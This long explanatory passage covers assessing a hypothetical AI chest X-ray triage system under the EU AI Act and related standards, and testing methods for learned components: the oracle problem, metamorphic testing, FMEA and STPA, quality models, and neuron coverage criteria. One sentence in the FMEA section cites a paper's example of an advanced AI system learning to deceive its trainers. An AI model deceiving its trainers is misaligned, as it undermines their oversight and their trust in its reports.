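The most important document for the X-ray system's performance is prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness. Its comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025). The entry describes the requirements as "high-level" and "horizontal", meaning that they apply across sectors. Requirements this broad could cover how providers choose metrics and report results, but they are unlikely to set a minimum sensitivity for pneumonia. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) notes in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that confidentiality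 rules cover ongoing standards projects, and it refers readers to their national standards body for details. Until the final text appears, developers planning tests have to guess what it will require.

Even after August 2028, a hospital may buy a system that nobody has assessed under these rules. A provider that lawfully sells one unit before then can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends in August 2030. Medical device law still applies throughout. The Commission also has until August 2027 to specify where it will limit AI Act duties because a sector's own law gives equal or better protection, so the X-ray system could still end up with fewer duties.

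### Who writes the standards

Private bodies are writing the missing standards, which will do much to settle what "appropriate" means. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that the public should know who drafts harmonised standards because the EU's Court of Justice had treated them as part of EU law in a 2016 ruling, *James Elliott Construction*. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. It also complained that a few large companies dominated the work.

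The European Commission replied that it monitors the drafting and reviews every finished standard before giving it legal effect. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. But it described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity and said it had no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and complies with the law. It had earlier told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

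The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of standards is a meaningful check on their substance. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions. Her office announced the decision on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

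None of this shows that the standards will be lax. Companies that build AI-based systems know a lot about testing them, and a committee without them would probably write worse rules. But setting a minimum accuracy also means deciding which harms to accept. Patients have an interest in how many missed pneumonias a standard allows, and they can't easily tell whether anyone on the committee represents them.

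### A well-run company with a poor model

Companies can already obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in 2023. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its work. The standard requires an organisation to set objectives for its use of AI, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor checks whether it does these things. The certificate applies to the organisation and does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

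Suppose the developer of the X-ray system applies for such a certificate. Its managers set a target of flagging at least 55% of pneumonias and record why they chose it. The engineers test the system on archived images from the original three hospitals, and it flags 60%. Someone signs the report, and the company sets up a complaints channel and schedules a review for the following year. The auditor finds everything in order and correctly issues the certificate.

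Suppose 100 images are waiting at the buyer's hospital, 20 of them from patients with pneumonia. The system flags 12 of the pneumonia patients and 30 of the other 80 patients. The radiologist reads the 42 flagged images first, so the 8 missed pneumonia patients are between 43rd and 100th in the queue. Their average position is 71.5, compared with 50.5 if the order were random. The average wait for pneumonia patients falls because the 12 flagged patients gain more than the 8 missed patients lose, but the missed patients, who are 4 in 10 of those the system was bought to help, wait longer on average.

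A good management system under ISO/IEC 42001 probably would not leave the model in this state for long, especially here, because the radiologist eventually reads every image and the hospital can count the misses. A company that collects those counts and acts on them will probably improve its product. But a hospital needs a test of the product to learn how many pneumonias the system misses today, because the certificate doesn't include that information.

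EN 18286 relates more closely to the product, because it is meant to help providers meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. But it is also a management standard, and a provider could follow it and still set the same target of 55%. The notified body would then have to reject the target as inappropriate, with no harmonised standard on accuracy to refer to.

### Documents or measured performance

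Critics say the Act requires documents where it should require measured performance. Nessler and colleagues made this criticism of a draft of the Act in 2023 and proposed a statistical test procedure instead. The criticism is stronger now because the standards are late and the only one harmonised so far is about organisation. The 2026 amendment also lets small and medium-sized providers, and some larger ones, submit simplified technical documentation on a form that notified bodies must accept.

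The charge is partly unfair, because the documents must contain measurements. A provider's technical file must include its test reports, the metrics it used, and the system's accuracy for each group of people it is meant for. A notified body that distrusts these results can order more tests. The Act therefore requires providers to measure performance, but it doesn't specify what result counts as a failure.

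Defenders of the Act reply that, as with ALTAI, no single threshold could suit every system. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists exam scoring, the sorting of job applications and robot-assisted surgery as high-risk uses. Even for chest X-rays alone, a sensitivity of 60% might be tolerable in a system that only changes the order in which scans are read, but disastrous in one that sends patients home. A number written into the law would also go out of date as models improve. Some critics think the Act already demands too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains of overregulation and calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real".

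This reply rules out a single threshold for all AI, but few critics need one. Aviation's five levels already set software requirements according to how much harm a failure would cause. A standard could likewise require the X-ray provider to specify which patients the system is for, weigh the harm of a missed case against that of a false alarm, use this to set a minimum sensitivity, and show on new images that the system exceeds it. Thresholds would differ between products, but an outsider could check how the provider arrived at each one.

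The amendment directs the Commission to request standards that help providers comply with both the AI Act and the law of their own sector. Such a standard for medical devices could be much more specific than one that covers all sectors. Until such standards exist, two notified bodies could disagree about whether the same 60% is "appropriate", much as the radiologist and the physician disagreed about over-reliance.

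### A map from norms to components

Developers also need to know which part of their system a legal requirement applies to. In *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025) point out that developers struggled to translate the EU's data protection law into technical measures, and expect the same trouble with the AI Act. They propose a shared vocabulary that links the functions of a system's components to the norms that apply to the system.

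A developer would first describe each component by its function, chosen from a fixed list that might include "classify image" or "rank items". The description would also cover the component's inputs and outputs, the origin of its data and its dependence on other components. The vocabulary would then connect each function to aspects of trustworthiness, such as the seven European requirements, and mark each connection as positive, negative or uncertain. For example, a component that recommends items supports technical robustness by behaving consistently, but may worsen bias by favouring items that are already popular. The proposed tool would let the developer enter a description and see the relevant norms.

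For the X-ray system, the map might connect the scoring function to accuracy, the three hospitals to representative data, and the worklist to human oversight. It could also show that the worklist depends on the score, so an error in the score affects how people work with the worklist. An engineer would find this more useful than the phrase "human agency and oversight" alone, and it could help a team avoid forgetting a duty.

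The proposal is still an early design, without a finished vocabulary or a trial on real systems. Di Scala and colleagues say it should only inform an assessment, not serve as a "stamp of approval". A larger problem is that the links depend on the kind of function a component performs, while compliance depends on how well it performs it. An excellent pneumonia classifier and a poor one both classify images, so they would look identical on the map if they had the same inputs, outputs and data sources. To tell them apart, an assessor has to run them on images and decide which of their answers are right.

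## Testing and failure analysis without a written specification

Testers of conventional software can usually look up the right answers in its specification. A learned component has no such specification, and this affects the tests, the methods for anticipating failures and the standard lists of qualities.

### From a requirement to a test

Suppose the specification of a dose calculator reads "Refuse any single dose above 1,000 mg." A tester picks values around the limit, where programmers often make mistakes, and writes down before running the test that the calculator should accept 999 mg and 1,000 mg and refuse 1,001 mg. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) shows such a test in code, where one line compares the actual output with the expected one. That line is the test oracle, meaning whatever determines whether an output is right. If the calculator accepts 1,001 mg,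 the tester knows it is faulty without asking a pharmacist.

A tester checking the requirement "Flag every image that shows pneumonia" can pick an image from the archive, but the expected result depends on whether that image shows pneumonia, and the requirement doesn't define how to determine that. A radiologist might make it more precise by describing a cloudy white area where the lung should be dark. This would help a medical student, but nobody knows how to turn "cloudy" into a reliable rule about brightness values. With such a rule, the hospital would not need a learned component. There is also no threshold like the 1,000 mg limit that separates healthy lungs from those with pneumonia.

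The word "every" is also a problem, because no classifier catches every pneumonia. The developer would restate the requirement as a rate, say 95%, and a single missed pneumonia would then no longer prove that the system breaks its requirement. Unlike a wrong answer from the dose calculator, which is a bug that a programmer must fix, the miss may be among the 5 in 100 that the hospital agreed to accept.

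### Labels in place of a specification

The developer supplies examples instead of a rule. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* (Zeller), an industrial case study from Siemens, calls this "specification by example". *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kuwajima and Ishikawa, 2019) treats collecting training data as part of designing the component, and collecting test data as part of setting its requirements. Gaps are much harder to notice in examples than in a written specification. A reviewer can see that a specification never mentions patients with pacemakers, but may not notice that they are missing from 100,000 images.

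The labels also contain errors. Suppose the developer tests on 1,000 images, 200 of them from patients who have pneumonia. The radiologists' reports mention pneumonia for 180 of these patients and for 40 of the other 800. A perfect component would flag exactly the 200 patients with pneumonia. It would match only 180 of the 220 positive labels, so its measured sensitivity would be 82%, compared with 100% for a component that copied all the radiologists' mistakes.

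If the labeling mistakes are random, a large training set can partly average them out, and several experts can reread the test images. Consistent mistakes are worse. If radiologists at the three original hospitals tend to overlook pneumonia behind the heart, the component will probably learn to overlook it too, and a test with labels from the same hospitals will count each miss as a correct answer.

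Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems*, reviewed 27 studies of AI in settings such as vehicles and industrial equipment. They suggest that early faults in data may become part of the training baseline and remain hard to detect in operation. Only three of the studies dealt with label quality, while 14 dealt with inaccurate or noisy values.

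Experts disagree about other labels. One radiologist may see early pneumonia in a faint shadow that another considers an old scar. The developer can use the majority label from three radiologists, but two-to-one and unanimous votes then count equally in the test. A CT scan, a laboratory test or the patient's progress over the next week might show which reading is right. Most archived images come without this evidence, but a developer who pays for it gets a much better oracle.

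### The oracle problem

This difficulty is usually called the *oracle problem*. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines it as a situation in which verifying the result of a test is extremely hard or impossible. The problem is older than modern AI, and *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) cites work from 1982 on "non-testable" systems. A conventional example is the simulation of a new aircraft wing. Equations define the right answer there, even if nobody can solve them exactly, whereas no equation defines pneumonia.

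Sifakis builds a distinction on this difference. In a technical system, correctness is a mathematical relation between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is a controller that receives a measured distance and issues a speed command. Suppose $d$ is the distance to an obstacle in metres, the brakes can slow the vehicle by $a$ metres per second every second, and the vehicle must always be able to stop in time. If we ignore reaction time, a correct speed $v$ satisfies

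$$v \le \sqrt{2ad}$$

With $a = 6$ and $d = 48$, the limit is 24 metres per second, so a command of 23 is acceptable and a command of 25 is wrong. A computer can check millions of commands this way, whether a programmer wrote the controller or a developer trained it.

A non-technical system has sensory or linguistic inputs or outputs that somebody must interpret. Sifakis gives the example of a language model answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. To check the answer, a tester has to understand the question and know something about the world. The tester could confirm this answer in an atlas, and Sifakis accepts that testers can validate factual answers objectively.

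Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a cough, and it replies that the cough will probably pass but that the patient should see a doctor if a fever lasts three days. One physician may find this advice sensible, while another may consider it dangerous for a 70-year-old smoker. Any judgment of the reply, whether by a person or another language model, depends on values and on assumptions about the patient.

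*A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) makes the same distinction and places classifiers, such as the X-ray component, among non-technical systems. It counts chess programs and weather forecasting as technical, even when they use AI. An AI-based system therefore doesn't necessarily have an oracle problem.

The boundary between the two groups is blurred. An X-ray image is a grid of numbers and its score is a number, so only the required relation between them lacks a mathematical definition. Sifakis treats self-driving cars as technical systems, while *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* classifies autonomous systems in general as non-technical. Either classification can be right, depending on the test. In a simulator, the position of every vehicle is a known number and "no collision" is a formula, but on a real road somebody first has to establish what was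 in front of the camera. It therefore seems more useful to apply the distinction to each property being tested than to a whole system.

### Tests that work without a known right answer

Software testers have long tested programs whose right answers they don't know, so they have good ways to handle the oracle problem. *Opening the Software Engineering Toolbox for the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Ahuja, Belaid and colleagues, 2020) describes two methods that testers have used on neural networks. One is differential testing, in which a tester gives the same inputs to several systems built for the same task and investigates where they disagree. This works poorly if the systems make the same errors, which *Software Testing for Machine Learning* warns can happen. Three X-ray products trained on the same archive, for example, would probably share the mistakes in its labels.

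Metamorphic testing needs only one system. The tester states how the output should respond to a given change in the input, a rule known as a metamorphic relation. Ahuja and colleagues give the example of software that ranks job applicants, where adding relevant keywords to a résumé should improve its rank, even if nobody has defined what the rank should be. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (2019) calls metamorphic testing a prominent technique for programs without an oracle.

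For the X-ray component, a sensible relation is that slightly brightening an image must not change the flag. If $t$ is the threshold and $x + \delta$ is the image with $\delta$ added to every brightness value, the relation is

$$f_\theta(x) \ge t \iff f_\theta(x+\delta) \ge t$$

A tester could proceed like this:

1. Choose $\delta$. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a change of 5 is hard to see. Radiologists look at a sample of pairs and confirm that they would read both images alike.
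2. Take 500 images from the buyer's hospital. They don't need labels.
3. Run the component on each image before and after brightening, and compare the flags.

The radiologists' check in the first step has precedents. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) mentions earlier research that based requirements for machine vision on image changes that make no difference to human vision.

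Suppose the threshold is 0.5. One image scores 0.62 before brightening and 0.60 after, so it keeps its flag and passes. Another drops from 0.51 to 0.48 and loses its flag. The patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, so one of these two answers must be wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which. If 10 of the 500 images gain or lose a flag, the component has made at least 10 errors in 1,000 answers. Demanding zero changes would be too strict, because some images may score so close to the threshold that a tiny change moves them across it. The hospital has to decide how many changes it will tolerate.

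Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. If 100 of the 500 patients have pneumonia and the component misses the same 40 before and after brightening, it passes on all 40. A component that gives every image a score of zero passes on all 500. The software might also adjust every image to a standard brightness before scoring it, so that the network receives nearly the same numbers twice. The pass may then result from that adjustment rather than from the learned function. At best, a pass shows that this particular change did not affect the flag on these images. Some methods can prove that no small change to a given image affects the flag, but such a proof still covers only one narrow property.

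Testers can catch more faults with this method by adding relations. For example, inserting a realistic patch of pneumonia into an image of a healthy lung should raise the score, so a component that always returns zero would fail. Each relation supplies part of the missing specification, and a radiologist can often state such a part without being able to state the whole. However, Ahuja and colleagues leave open whether existing tools are sufficient and how to agree on acceptance criteria.

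### Failure modes and effects analysis

Engineers also try to anticipate failures before testing reveals them. One established method is failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists among the basic tools of safety-critical design. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, mention its use on the space shuttle and in American nuclear plants and describe seven steps. Here they are applied to the power supply of the server that runs the X-ray system:

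1. List what each part is supposed to do. The power supply provides electricity.
2. List the ways it can go wrong, known as failure modes. The power supply stops working.
3. Describe the effect and score its severity from 1 to 10. The system stops flagging images, and the radiologist reads them in order of arrival. Severity: 4.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely it is. A component wears out. Occurrence: 3.
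5. Identify the controls that would reveal the failure, and give a higher score the more likely it is to escape them. An alarm sounds immediately. Detection: 1.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number, in this case 12.
7. Recommend actions, starting with the highest numbers.

The same steps are harder to apply to the learned component. Its main failure mode is a low score for an image that shows pneumonia. The team might give this failure 8 for severity and also 8 for detection, because nothing reveals the failure until the radiologist reaches the image. But the team also needs an occurrence score.

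Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is unsuitable for AI-based systems because it was made for hardware. Physical parts fail at random, for example because of radiation, and engineers can measure their failure rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from design faults, recur under the same conditions, and can be removed only by changing the design. Khlaaf concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is infeasible and does little to uncover the faults that matter, and that the problem is at least as bad for learned components. FMEA also examines parts separately, so it can miss failures caused by their interactions.

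The X-ray component's failure rate depends on the mix of cases. The trade magazine Quality Digest advises manufacturers to base the occurrence score on validation data, so that 94% accuracy gives a failure rate of about 6%. Suppose the component misses 2% of ordinary pneumonias and half of those behind the heart. If one pneumonia in 12 in the validation data is behind the heart, the component misses 6% overall. At a hospital where one in four is behind the heart, it misses 14%.

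Adding a second copy of the component as a backup doesn't help much either, because both copies miss exactly the same patients. By contrast, two power supplies that fail independently, each on 1% of days, will both be out on about one day in 10,000. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites a similar finding about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Agents built on the same model often fail together, so engineers cannot simply multiply their reliabilities.

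FMEA can be done without measured failure rates, so Khlaaf's premise does not hold for every form of it. Many radiotherapy departments apply FMEA to the steps of a process, and *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy* says that professionals study potential failures "independent of their actual occurrence". In *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, three physicists agreed on the scores.

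But the occurrence score is then an expert opinion, and multiplying it by two other scores can make it look more precise than it is. A deadly failure with scores of 10, 2 and 3 gets a risk priority number of 60, the same as a minor one with scores of 3, 4 and 5. According to *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, wide use of the number has revealed important limitations, and car industry associations in America and Germany have introduced an alternative.

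### Adapting FMEA to machine learning

Khlaaf's objection applies directly to some adaptations. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses an occurrence scale that rates failures as "inevitable" above a frequency of 5%, so components that miss 6% and 30% of pneumonias would both get the worst score. The analysis also reduces the causes of a faulty prediction to hardware failure, an unstable model and improper input. None of these covers a component that consistently misses pneumonia behind the heart because the labels it was trained on missed it too.

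*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of the problem by analysing the development process instead of the model. It divides the process into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback, and lists possible failures and remedies for each. For example, an unrepresentative test set can give a false sense of reliability, and the remedy is to test with real-world data. Systematic faults originate in steps like these, so it makes sense to look for them there. Some remedies are weak, though. One entry's remedy for inadequate data preparation is to document what the team did, which makes the problem easier to find but doesn't fix it.

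The 2025 version kept the traditional scores and acknowledged that the method still needed a proof of concept. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. It introduces new criteria for all three scores because the traditional ones were ambiguous. It also adds a stage for defining the problem and analysing hazards to the whole system, and another for constructing the reference answers. These changes support much of Khlaaf's criticism, but they also suggest that engineers can repair FMEA rather than abandon it.

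Pan and colleagues extend the analysis beyond individual components to their interactions and to the people and organisations around them. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no component seems to have failed on its own. They also acknowledge that failure rates are usually missing, because incident records rarely include how much people used the system. Ten incidents could mean ten failures in a hundred uses or in a million.

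When nobody has observed a failure in practice, its occurrence score can be little more than a guess. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an advanced AI system that learns to deceive the people training it. The paper rates the occurrence of this failure as "low but non-zero", which could mean one in ten or one in a billion.

Khlaaf recommends frameworks that start with hazards from the whole system and the conditions it is designed for, and points to the American military standard MIL-STD-882E. This approach can be combined with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) uses FMEA to sort failures of AI agents and calibrates its risk scores to the standard's categories.

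System theoretic process analysis (STPA) also looks at the whole system. Analysts map who or what controls each process and ask when an action, or the lack of one, would be unsafe, but they don't score likelihood. For the X-ray system, they might examine what happens when a physician takes a missing flag as reassurance. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to the development of text-to-image systems. FMEA produced a list of failure modes with risk priority numbers, while STPA produced unsafe actions and corresponding safety requirements. The X-ray system lacks requirements, so STPA may be the better starting point there.

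Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people in industry who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviews suggest that both methods could give this work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. They recorded first reactions, so they don't show whether either method prevents harm.

Khlaaf's argument is therefore strong against occurrence scores that treat a test result as a fixed failure rate, but weaker against using FMEA to list systematically what can go wrong. Even that list depends on a specification, because Khlaaf defines a failure as the inability to perform a required function or to perform it within specified limits. If nobody has specified the function, two teams may disagree about whether a low score for a faint shadow is a failure. Pan and colleagues name the lack of an agreed definition of failure as one of the main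 challenges for AI reliability.

### Extending quality models to AI

Quality models are one place to look for such definitions. Kuwajima and Ishikawa examined SQuaRE, the family of ISO/IEC standards that includes the quality model 25010, to find out which of its measures still work for machine learning. Measures that count functions work poorly. A conventional program with 20 specified functions is 95% complete if one is missing. The X-ray component has one large function, "flag pneumonia", so counting functions reveals almost nothing about how complete it is.

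Kuwajima and Ishikawa suggest that experts in the field split the data into smaller groups and evaluate each one. For the X-ray component, age, sex and whether the patient stood or lay down could give eight groups. Suppose the component flags at least 90% of pneumonias in six groups and between 85% and 90% in the other two. The component is then 75% complete with a pass mark of 90% and 100% complete with a pass mark of 85%. The split is useful because it reveals weak groups, but the result also depends on how the experts choose the groups.

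Another measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a program and helps reviewers judge how hard the program will be to maintain. Kuwajima and Ishikawa point out that a learned component has only one such path. A carefully trained network and one with random parameters would therefore get the same score. They also compared SQuaRE with the European ethics guidelines, found that it did not cover most of them, and proposed adding fairness, privacy and risks to human autonomy.

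In 2023, ISO/IEC published 25059, a quality model for AI systems. The mapping study *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues, August 2026) covers 33 studies from January 2020 to January 2026. The most common complaint, made in 13 of them, was that existing quality models are inadequate. Some of these studies criticise 25059 for having too few characteristics specific to AI, no metrics or thresholds, and no specific test methods for its key characteristics. Another finds gaps in its coverage of the EU's AI Act.

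The figure of 13 may exaggerate how common the complaint is, because "quality model" was one of the search terms and researchers who propose a new model have a reason to criticise the old one. The lack of metrics and thresholds is still a real obstacle.

Researchers have mostly responded with more models. Of the 33 studies Hamdani and colleagues reviewed, eleven extend an existing model or create a new one. One extension, for safety-critical systems, adds three characteristics and 35 sub-characteristics. One study proposes metrics and measurement methods for ISO/IEC 25059, but only two studies contribute a tool. Hamdani and colleagues consider much of the work conceptual, with too little validation in industry.

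## Code coverage and its neural-network versions

Quality models for AI lack agreed metrics and thresholds, but conventional testing has code coverage, a metric with an obvious target. Code coverage is the share of a program that a set of tests has executed. Testers can measure it without knowing the correct output for any test, so researchers who faced the oracle problem had good reason to look for a version that works on neural networks.

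### Coverage of a five-line program

The X-ray system's worklist software might contain this function:

```
def queue_position(analysed, score):
    position = "normal"
    if analysed and score >= 0.5:
        position = "front"
    return position
```

It moves an image to the front of the queue if the analysis succeeded and the score is at least 0.5. The check on `analysed` is there because the software may still hold the previous patient's score when an analysis fails. Suppose the programmer types "or" instead of "and" by mistake. A tester could run any of these four tests:

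| Test | Analysis succeeded? | Score | Correct position | Position with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.8 | Front | Front |
| B | No | 0.2 | Normal | Normal |
| C | Yes | 0.2 | Normal | Front |
| D | No | 0.8 | Normal | Front |

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Test A executes every statement, so it alone gives 100% coverage.

Branch coverage also requires each decision to be both true and false at some point during testing. Tests A and B achieve this, but the faulty program passes both.

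Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation requires for its most critical software, is stricter. The decision in the third line has two conditions, and the tests must show that each one can change the outcome while the other stays the same. In the correct program, A and C show this for the score, and A and D show it for the analysis. For the faulty program, the tester needs B, C and D instead. Either way, the tester runs C and D, and both expose the mistake.

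A tester can learn something definite from an unexecuted branch. If no test reaches the fourth line, nobody has seen what happens to a flagged image, and a typing error there would go unnoticed. The tester can read the line, work out which input would reach it and look up the requirement it serves. If no requirement exists, the line may not belong in the program.

An executed branch is weaker evidence. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) explains that testers rely on code coverage partly because they assume that inputs covering the same part of the code either all fail or all succeed. That assumption is reasonable for this function. Scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 lead to the same line, so testing one of them gives good evidence about the others.

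But coverage cannot reveal missing code. If the programmer had forgotten the check on `analysed`, tests A and C would reach 100% on all three criteria. Nothing would then prompt the tester to run test D, in which an old score sends the wrong image to the front.

### Why one image executes the whole network

Leaving out some details, the code that runs a neural network can be very short:

```
for weights, bias in layers:
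    x = maximum(0, weights @ x + bias)
return x
```

Each pass through the loop calculates one layer by multiplying the incoming numbers by the layer's parameters, adding constants and replacing negative results with zero. Processing a single X-ray image runs every line, so the first test brings statement and branch coverage to 100%. This would happen even if the parameters were random numbers, because what the network has learned is in the parameters, not in the code.

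Still, there is something like a branch here. Each neuron, meaning one unit of a layer, either passes on a positive number or outputs zero. In 2017 Pei and colleagues presented DeepXplore, a testing framework that counts neurons instead of lines. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, describe its measure, *neuron coverage*, as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold $t$ for at least one test input. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of tests and $a_n(x)$ the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$, then

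$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{\left|\{\,n\in N:\ \max_{x\in T}a_n(x)>t\,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

### Full coverage and a missed pneumonia

Imagine a tiny network that receives only two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $u$, is the cloudiness of the open part of the lungs, and the second, $v$, is the cloudiness of the part behind the heart. It has four neurons:

$$n_1=\max(0,u-0.5),\quad n_2=\max(0,0.5-u)$$
$$n_3=\max(0,v-0.5),\quad n_4=\max(0,0.5-v)$$

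The network then calculates $s = n_1-n_2+0.2\,(n_3-n_4)$ and flags the image if $s$ is above zero. The factor of 0.2 is too small, perhaps because the training data contained few pneumonias behind the heart.

| Image | $u$ | $v$ | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | $n_4$ | $s$ | Flag? | Pneumonia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.48 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.48 | No | No |
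| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.32 | No | Yes |

With a threshold of 0.25, the first two images activate all four neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%. Both answers are correct, and a tester who relies on coverage would stop testing. But the network misses the third patient's pneumonia, which is behind the heart.

In the five-line program, two inputs that take the same branch are processed the same way. In the network, each neuron's value for the third image matches its value for one of the first two. Only the combination of values is new, and neuron coverage does not measure combinations.

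### Finer ways of counting

Researchers soon proposed stricter criteria. The definitions below follow Chen and colleagues, except the last, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023.

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | The tests reach more sections of each neuron's usual output range, which the tester divides into *k* parts |
| Neuron boundary coverage | The tests push more neurons above or below their usual range |
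| Strong neuron activation coverage | The tests push more neurons above their usual range |
| Top-k neuron coverage | More neurons are among the *k* most active in their layer for some test |
| Sign-sign coverage, modelled on MC/DC | The tests show for more pairs of neurons that a change of sign in one affects the sign of the other, in the next layer |
| Surprise coverage | The tests include more different degrees of departure from the training data |
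| Neural Coverage (NLC) | The outputs of the neurons in each layer spread out more and vary together more |

The "usual range" is the range of outputs a neuron produces on the training data. Dividing this range into sections would not make the third image increase coverage, because all four of its values fall into sections that the first two images have reached. The third image would increase coverage under a criterion that counts pairs of neurons active together, since $n_2$ and $n_3$ had never been active together. Four neurons form 6 pairs, but a layer of 1,000 forms 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) leaves such a criterion out of its experiments because the computation required grows exponentially. Even if a criterion led the tester to the third image, somebody would still have to recognise that it shows pneumonia.

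### Does higher coverage mean finding more errors?

Researchers who proposed coverage criteria often supported them by showing that coverage rose when they added adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to make a network err. Chen and colleagues noticed that this also made the test set larger. They measured a k-multisection coverage of 58.53% on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of objects. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

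In their main study they therefore kept the size of the test sets fixed. They used nine combinations of network and dataset, for tasks including image recognition, steering a car and recognising spoken words. For each combination and each way of making adversarial inputs, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, choosing the share of adversarial inputs in each set at random. They calculated the Spearman correlation between coverage and that share, which is 1 if both rank the test sets in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed.

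If coverage reflected the ability to reveal errors, the two should have been clearly positively correlated. For k-multisection coverage, the correlation reached 0.4, the level Chen and colleagues call moderate, in only one of 29 cases and was negative in 13. Strong neuron activation coverage did best among the criteria that count neurons, but its correlation reached 0.4 in only five cases.

One version of surprise coverage was more promising, with at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine combinations. But the result depended heavily on the upper limit set for surprise, which nobody knew how to choose. For one network, lowering that limit changed the correlation from 0.68 to −0.86. Chen and colleagues left the MC/DC-style measure out of the main study because it takes too long to calculate for large networks.

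They also built test sets from ordinary inputs alone, and no criterion correlated even moderately with the error rate. This is only limited evidence against coverage, because error rates vary little between such sets. If a network misclassifies 35% of all images, about 95% of random sets of 1,000 images will have error rates between 32% and 38%. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also used ordinary images but counted faults instead of errors. They grouped misclassified images with similar features and treated each group as one fault. Forty missed pneumonias behind the heart might count as a single fault, which makes sense because they probably have the same cause. They drew 60 random samples at each of several sizes, using five networks and four datasets. Most correlations between coverage and the number of faults were not statistically significant,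 though a few reached about 0.36.

A measure called *geometric diversity* did better, with correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.39. A separate network turns each image into a list of features, and the measure is the squared volume that these lists span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1, while two similar images with features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) score only 0.01. The tester doesn't need to run the network under test, so the measure also works for products whose internals are secret.

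Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that diversity "far outperforms" coverage. Diversity was certainly more consistent, but all of these correlations are weak by Chen and colleagues' standard. With 60 samples, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be significant, and some of the significant correlations for diversity were barely larger than the non-significant ones for coverage. The study therefore supports doubting coverage more strongly than it supports preferring diversity.

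### A criterion that can fall when testers add tests

Yuan and colleagues designed NLC to avoid arbitrary thresholds. It uses the covariance of each pair of neurons in a layer, which measures how their outputs vary together. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. If layer $l$ has $m_l$ neurons, then

$$\mathrm{NLC}=\sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\mathrm{cov}(a_i,a_j)\right|$$

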